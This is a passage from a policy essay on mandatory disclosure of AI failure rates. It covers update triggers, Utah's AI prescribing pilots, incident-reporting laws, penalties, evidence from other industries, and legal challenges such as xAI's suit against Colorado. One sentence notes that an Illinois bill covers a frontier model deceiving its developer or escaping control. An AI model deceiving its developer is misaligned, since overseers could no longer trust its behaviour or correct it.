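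| Failure rate outside the stated interval | Two random samples in a row show a rate above 3.1% | Investigate, and report the new rate within 30 days |
| Serious incident | A patient reacts to a drug after a draft omitted an allergy | Warn every hospital within 72 hours, then revise the entry |

A developer can't see a new use or a change in one hospital's records unless the hospital reports it, so the rule also needs to require deployers to report both. It should let developers skip the full test for changes that can't affect the text, such as a new button colour.

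The fourth trigger requires two samples because one would cause too many false alarms. If the true failure rate stays at 2% and experts check 400 random drafts every month, chance alone would push the measured rate above 3.1% in about 6% of months. The developer would then have a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the experts check another 400 drafts after each high result, and only a second result above 3.1% triggers an update, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, this rule would still trigger an update in the first month about two-thirds of the time.

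Each statement should carry a version number and a date, and the developer should keep old statements available. Colorado's draft Rule 6.4 would require a deployer, after an adverse decision, to tell the person who developed the system and give its version number, if it has one. A rejected job applicant could then look up what the developer had disclosed about that version at the time.

### What early use can reveal

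Some failures appear only when real people use a system, and Utah is testing a way to look for them. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot there in which AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

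Testing on stored cases can show how often the system agrees with a dermatologist, but not whether patients at home will take usable photographs, mention a pregnancy or report that a cream is burning them. The first few hundred patients can supply that evidence while a doctor is still watching closely.

Physician reviews of the first 500 patients can't provide much evidence about rare harms. If physicians found no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they found none among all 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. After that, physicians would see it only if it appeared in the weekly sample.

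The state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds some protection. It lasts 12 months, and all parties must approve in writing any changes to Nolla's safety plan. Nolla may share data with the state and with auditors the state has vetted, but must remove patients' identities from individual records used for outside validation. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm caused by the system's outputs. That last condition would suit any disclosure rule, because it stops a company from using its list of failures as a waiver.

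Loosening human review has been contentious in an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that reviewers later sample about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It added that the company reports monthly, that reviewers score disagreements between the AI and the physician for risk, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes episodic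 in such designs.

The state's answer is convincing for the first stage, but the critics worry mainly about the later ones. The department promised that the system must show "consistent safety" before review loosens, but gave no number. A published pass mark would reassure people more. For the summary system, clinicians could check every draft line by line until 300 in a row contained no invented diagnosis or omitted allergy. A system that failed in 2% of drafts would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing on its first 300 drafts, so the hospital would almost certainly keep checking. The count would restart whenever the developer replaced the model.

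### Reporting incidents and flaws

US law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, harms consumers, matters to investors or falls under industry-specific rules.

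| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois frontier law | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors | Four business days |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or 10 after a death |

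If a summary omitted a patient's allergy and the patient died as a result, the death would probably fall outside all three American rules. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers events such as an injury caused by losing control of a frontier model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and the omission fits neither example. If the FDA classed the system as a medical device, its developer would have 30 days to report a death. In the EU, most incidents involving medical devices are handled under the medical device rules.

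Even a prompt report may not reveal what went wrong. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. In the hospital's case, investigators would have to work out whether the system omitted the allergy or the clinician deleted it. They would need the record as it stood that day, the system's original draft and version number, and the clinician's edits.

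The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal that would require reports of the most serious events, including deaths, and allow voluntary reports of near-misses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that broad reporting duties could produce useless paperwork and invite lawsuits. The Future Society replied that companies that learn from shared reports can show a court they acted responsibly.

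Thierer's worry about paperwork is fair if staff have to write a report for each near-miss. Clinicians in the hospital might catch 14 faulty drafts a day, and nobody would fill in 14 forms. But their corrections are the best evidence of how the system fails, and that evidence would be lost if reporting were voluntary. The software could automatically count corrections to allergies and diagnoses and send the developer monthly totals, along with the number of drafts.

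Outsiders also find flaws, and according to Stanford HAI they now tend either to email the developer, who may not reply, or to complain on social media. The researchers behind its proposed disclosure centre want a public record of known flaws and how developers responded. A disclosure rule should treat a credible outside report as giving the developer knowledge of the flaw, so that the developer has to investigate it and can't later claim the failure was unknown.

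### Penalties for false, missing and outdated statements

In Illinois, false statements, missing documents, skipped audits and unreported incidents all carry fines that depend on severity. The maximum is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that. A disclosure rule should treat false, missing and outdated statements separately, because developers have different incentives for each and proving each requires different evidence.

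A statement is false if it misrepresents what the developer did or found, such as by reporting 20 failures when markers counted 60. The penalty should grow with sales. Suppose a false rate brings a developer $2 million in extra profit, and the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering it. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the lie unprofitable, leaving aside the damage to the company's reputation. But a developer that followed its filed plan and reported every result shouldn't be fined if its figure turns out to be wrong, because about one 95% interval in 20 will miss the true rate even if the developer does everything properly. Illinois similarly excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

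A missing statement is the easiest violation to prove. The regulator should stop new sales until the developer files one and charge a daily fine for systems already in use. If a developer with a 6% failure rate would lose less by not filing than by reporting that rate, it would not file. Illinois already has a daily penalty of $1,000 for large frontier developers that don't file a required statement about their ownership and contacts, but that amount is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

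For an outdated statement, the penalty should run from the day the developer knew, or should have known, that a trigger had occurred. Its logs would normally show when it changed the model or received the second high sample. A developer that reported a harmless change a week late might deserve only a warning. One that knew its new version omitted more allergies but left the old rate on display should face the same penalty as for a false statement, because hospitals would be relying on a number it knew was wrong.

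## Does compulsory disclosure reduce harm, and what are the objections to it?

Compulsory disclosure seems to have reduced harm in some industries, including mining and drinking water, but nobody has shown that it reduces harm from AI. It tends to work when the law requires measured facts and the company has a reason to care who sees them. General warnings to users achieve very little. In the United States, a rule requiring companies to disclose test results would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but no court has ruled on the merits of the most relevant case, xAI's suit against Colorado.

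### How disclosure could protect patients

A disclosure rule could change what a hospital buys, even though it forbids nothing. Suppose one summary system fails in 2% of drafts and a competitor's fails in 6%. A hospital that generates 1,000 drafts a day and knows both rates can choose the first system and avoid 40 faulty drafts a day. The competitor then has a commercial reason to improve.

The required tests also show the developer's own engineers where the system fails, so they may improve it before any customer reads the disclosure. If a patient is injured because the system omitted her allergy, the filed results show what the developer knew when it sold the system, which her lawyer might otherwise spend years trying to prove.

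### Who reads the disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure usually fails. People receive far more disclosures than they could read, often lack the background to understand them, and would often prefer advice to information. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because few people oppose them. One study of online software shoppers found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

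*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument alongside Archon Fung and colleagues' analysis of 18 disclosure policies. Fung's group found that public disclosures often fail or backfire because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. They thought disclosure could work if lawmakers designed it around the people who use the information.

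The hospital differs from someone who clicks past a licence agreement. Its purchasing team compares a handful of products, can ask a pharmacist or a statistician for help, and chooses for thousands of patients, who benefit even if none of them reads the disclosures. A regulator's staff also read disclosures as part of their job.

Expertise protects less once the system is in use. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct suggestions. These doctors knew that language models make mistakes, so the argument about expert readers applies much better to the people who buy a system than to the clinicians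 who check its drafts. It also doesn't apply to a clinic that has no purchasing team.

### Restaurants, water and mines

The evidence for the most famous success of compulsory disclosure is weaker than it first appeared. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data and no longer found the effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

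The evidence on drinking water is better. American water utilities must provide customers with an annual report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards, and larger utilities must mail it to them directly. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't switch water suppliers, so informed buying can't explain the reduction. Managers presumably wanted to avoid angry customers and awkward questions from local politicians.

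Evidence from mining suggests that the effect of disclosure depends on where the information appears. In 2010 Congress required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a regulator already published the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that safety citations then fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, compared with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. Investors were evidently more likely to see the records in a financial report than on a regulator's website.

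Both industries already had binding standards, and mines had regular inspections. The studies therefore show that disclosure can strengthen regulation, but not that it would work alone. A hospital summary system might be subject to a disclosure rule but no binding accuracy standard.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the closest thing to a real test of compulsory disclosure for AI, and the results are discouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the software. The summary compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the summary reports a ratio of 0.75 for women.

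Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit summaries from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. The researchers called the result "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

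Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants have no easy way to discover that software was involved.

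The audit also measures too little. The law doesn't require it to measure whether the tool picks good employees, and even a tool that picked applicants at random would have an almost perfect ratio. A failure-mode rule could avoid some of these problems by placing the duty on the developer, who can't easily deny selling the product, and by listing the covered products instead of letting users decide whether the rule applies to them.

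### What AI companies disclose voluntarily

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that competition alone does not seem to make AI companies open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information about their data, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

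The fall in scores overstates the decline in transparency, because the 2025 index covered different companies and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, applied stricter criteria to several items. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but didn't do so in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which a buyer would need to know before trusting the test scores.

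Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers. This fits the idea that expert buyers ask for information and get it. But five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from ranking near the top.

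Public pressure can produce disclosures quickly. When companies were asked for standard reports for the index in 2024, they revealed new information on 16.6 items on average. But a company can stop answering at any time, which is an argument for compulsion. The index also doesn't measure harm, so a company could score 95 and still sell a system that omits allergies.

### General warnings and specific ones

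TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reported on a review of 18 studies of how people respond to AI output that may be wrong (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026). The review found that general warnings that an AI system can make mistakes were among the easiest measures for organisations to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects. Few of the studies examined a real company's chatbot, and most recorded whether people relied on an answer but not whether they had doubted or checked it.

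*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 186 medical students were given three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

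That result is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. The students mostly ignored the advice anyway, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Because the cases were ambiguous, a student who followed the advice hadn't necessarily made a mistake. Still, the trial gives developers no evidence that one sentence at the bottom of the screen can replace a list of failures.

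Descriptions of specific failures look more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, a second saw suggestions from a simulated AI system that was supposedly 90% accurate, and a third saw the same suggestions plus, on ten of the 30 items, a note about how often the system failed on items of that type. Only three of the suggestions for those ten items were right.

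On reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, people who had both the suggestions and the notes did better than people working alone. The more important comparison here is with people who had only the suggestions, and the notes did not make people significantly more accurate overall. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The notes clearly helped people identify two similar kinds of woodpecker. Without them, people misled by the system's suggestions did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the notes removed that disadvantage. On fake reviews, the notes didn't help people correct the system's errors, apparently because they didn't know how to use the information. A reminder to open a scanned letter and look for allergies is more like the woodpecker note, because a clinician can act on it immediately.

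### Gaps between a rule and its purpose

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in laws that make developers disclose their training data. Each is a gap between what lawmakers want and what the law achieves.

The specification gap arises when the information a rule requires can't serve the rule's stated goal. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether her own medical records are in the data learns almost nothing from a "yes"; she would need to search the data. A duty to report "accuracy" has the same defect if it lets a developer leave out missed allergies.

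The enforcement gap is the lack of any means of making sure that companies' mandatory disclosures are accurate. Outsiders who have only the finished model usually can't work out what data it was trained on, since a model may have memorised a document without reproducing it. Failure rates are easier to check, which gives a failure-mode rule an advantage over the data rules that the paper criticises.

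Even if every disclosure is relevant and true, disclosure may not reduce harm, because developers and the public may carry on as before. A hospital may still buy a system with a 6% failure rate because it is cheaper or works with its existing software. A disclosure rule can't prevent that, which is probably the strongest reason to want something more than disclosure.

Guha and colleagues doubt that American agencies can verify the disclosures they receive. The researchers found no agency that was both well placed and well resourced to audit AI, and warned that relying on outside auditors means trusting both their independence and their accuracy. They would rather have the government collect reports of harm and supervise private auditors than create a new AI super-agency.

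A regulator wouldn't need much technical expertise to check patient summaries, but it may face other constraints. New York's agency missed most of the potential violations in its sample, even though much of the work was looking for documents on websites. Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one extra employee.

### Cost and small companies

In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its AI rules would cost businesses. Crenshaw, who wrote the Chamber's comments, asked the state to produce one and to phase in the most demanding duties if it wouldn't delay them all. The request is fair because nobody can judge whether a deadline is realistic without some idea of the work involved.

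But most of the Chamber's detailed complaints concern other duties. It objects to having to name every source of a person's data, list within 15 days every third party that holds relevant data, and reveal scores that might help someone copy a company's model. A developer can report that 20 of 1,000 drafts were faulty without doing any of these things.

Testing costs money, and small developers pay more per customer. If a clinician charges $150 an hour and needs 83 hours to mark 1,000 summaries, the test costs about $12,500. A developer with 200 hospital customers pays about $62 per customer, while one with two pays $6,250. If the smaller developer releases four major updates a year and tests each one, it pays $25,000 per customer annually. Guha and colleagues warn that AI regulation can entrench large companies in this way.

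Exempting small developers would be a poor solution, because a small company's mistake is just as dangerous to a patient with a penicillin allergy. Smaller tests with weaker claims would cost less and still inform the buyer. A shared set of marked records would spare each company the work of preparing its own.

### Gaming the published number

Companies may improve a published number without improving the product. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals then favoured healthier patients. Outcomes for the sickest patients worsened, and the researchers concluded that publishing the rates had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

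An AI developer can avoid difficult cases just as easily by making its system decline them, so developers should report the abstention rate alongside the error rate. The surgical example suggests that statistical adjustment alone won't stop this, because the people being measured often know more about the difficulty of a case than the adjustment captures. This is another reason for regulators to run some of their own tests.

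This objection applies to thresholds at least as much as to disclosure, because a developer whose system would be taken off the market at a failure rate of 3% has even more reason to manipulate the figure than one that only has to publish it.

### False reassurance

A list of failures might make clinicians careless about everything that isn't on it. Cabrera and colleagues found signs that people relied more on the AI system for items without a note. This was sensible in their experiment, because the system was right on 95% of those items, but a real list might leave out a failure the developer never found.

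Suppose 11 of the hospital's 20 faulty drafts each day involve scanned letters, and clinicians miss 30% of all faulty drafts, or six a day. An on-screen reminder reduces the share they miss among the scanned-letter drafts to 10%, or about one a day. But if they relax and miss 60% of the other nine, or about five, the total would still be roughly six, and the reminder would have moved the danger to different patients.

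Nobody seems to have measured this in a hospital, though a study could do so by planting errors and comparing results with and without the reminder. Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing can also cause false reassurance, because the company that posts a disclaimer may be advertising the same product as reliable.

### Disclosure as a liability shield

Developers might use disclosure to shift blame to their customers, though general disclaimers haven't proved very effective for this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's arguments that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues add that courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures to check rather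 than excusable faults in a tool.

More specific disclosures can shift more responsibility from developers to deployers. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that Colorado's new act divides fault between the two according to whether the deployer used the system as intended and whether the developer documented it adequately. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) adds that a developer isn't liable when a deployer's unintended use leads to a discriminatory decision. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to list as many inappropriate uses as possible.

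Some shifting of blame is reasonable. If the developer states that it never tested the summary system on records in Spanish, and the hospital uses it for them without any checks, the hospital deserves much of the responsibility. The same shift would be wrong in ordinary use. A clinician who knows that 2% of drafts are faulty still can't tell which ones, so the disclosure shouldn't make her responsible for every missed allergy. Colorado's act limits the problem a little by voiding contracts in which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. The proposed federal RISE Act would instead give immunity to developers that disclose.

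### Compelled speech under the First Amendment

The US Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require advertisements to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages speech. Several appeals courts have since applied this lenient test to health and safety information. Courts are much stricter with other compelled statements.

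The Court was stricter about mandatory disclosure in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against notices that California required of pregnancy clinics. It rejected one notice partly because a clinic might have had to print it in as many as 13 languages. But it said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

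A statement that 20 of 1,000 drafts failed a described test looks like that kind of disclosure. Courts would be more likely to block a law that made developers give opinions about their products' effects on society. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social-media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the requirement compelled them to take positions on contested subjects. An AI developer could argue that the state's definition of "hallucination" is also contested. The argument would be weaker if the law let the developer explain its disagreement beside the figure.

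xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's original AI act. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company made six constitutional claims, one of which treats developing a model as an "expressive act". Its main target was the duty to prevent discrimination, which it said would force developers to change their training data and instructions to suit the state's views. The Justice Department then joined the case and, as McDermott reports, argued that the act's disclosure requirements were themselves compelled speech.

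The 27 April order that paused enforcement was an agreement between xAI and Colorado, so it doesn't indicate how a court would rule. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court decides on xAI's request to block the law. xAI hadn't yet made that request. According to McDermott, it has 28 days to do so after Colorado adopts final rules for either the old act or its replacement. If the state finishes on its 1 January 2027 deadline, xAI would have until 29 January. HR Dive (2026) reports that the period starts when either new rules or a new law is adopted, and that xAI may file an amended complaint instead. The case was still open when Mills wrote about it in October.

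xAI has less to attack in the replacement act, because it dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and the disclosures about discrimination risk. Developers must still disclose mostly factual information about the product, and that requirement seems likely to survive a challenge. McDermott nonetheless expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the act.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, has raised a separate objection. According to Arnold & Porter, it proposed a policy statement in July 2026 suggesting that federal law may override even the new Colorado act, because the act's liability provisions could pressure developers to alter their models' outputs. A duty to report a measured failure rate creates no such pressure, and it would give customers more information about accuracy. But a developer couldn't be sure that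 the objection doesn't apply to such a duty until the commission or a court said so.

### Performance standards and liability as alternatives

A performance standard protects people who have no say in the purchase, such as patients, whether or not anyone reads the disclosure. If the law banned AI summary systems that failed in more than 3% of drafts, a hospital couldn't buy a cheaper one with a 6% failure rate, even if its managers didn't care about the failures.

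Choosing the limit is difficult. Suppose clinicians make serious mistakes in 3% of the summaries they write themselves. A limit of 1% would ban a system that fails in 2% of drafts, leaving patients with the clinicians' higher rate. A limit of 10% would accomplish almost nothing. To choose sensibly, regulators need to know the error rates of good products and unaided clinicians, which they would learn from a few years of comparable disclosures. Even then, a developer that has met the limit gains nothing from the regulator by doing better, whereas publishing failure rates continues to reward improvement. The American water rules do both, setting limits and requiring utilities to tell customers when they exceed them.

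Liability is attractive because the government doesn't need to choose a metric or a limit. A developer that pays for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, including those no regulator thought of. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability works poorly when injured people are unlikely to sue or when the company couldn't afford to pay. Both are plausible here, since a patient may never learn that software left out her allergy, and the developer may be a start-up with few assets.

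Suppose an AI system omits patients' allergies, causing $1 million of harm a year, and the developer could prevent these omissions for $300,000. If patients recover compensation for only a tenth of the harm, the developer expects to pay $100,000 and has no financial reason to fix the problem. If disclosed test results and version records help patients recover four-tenths, the developer expects to pay $400,000, so fixing the problem costs less than compensating them.
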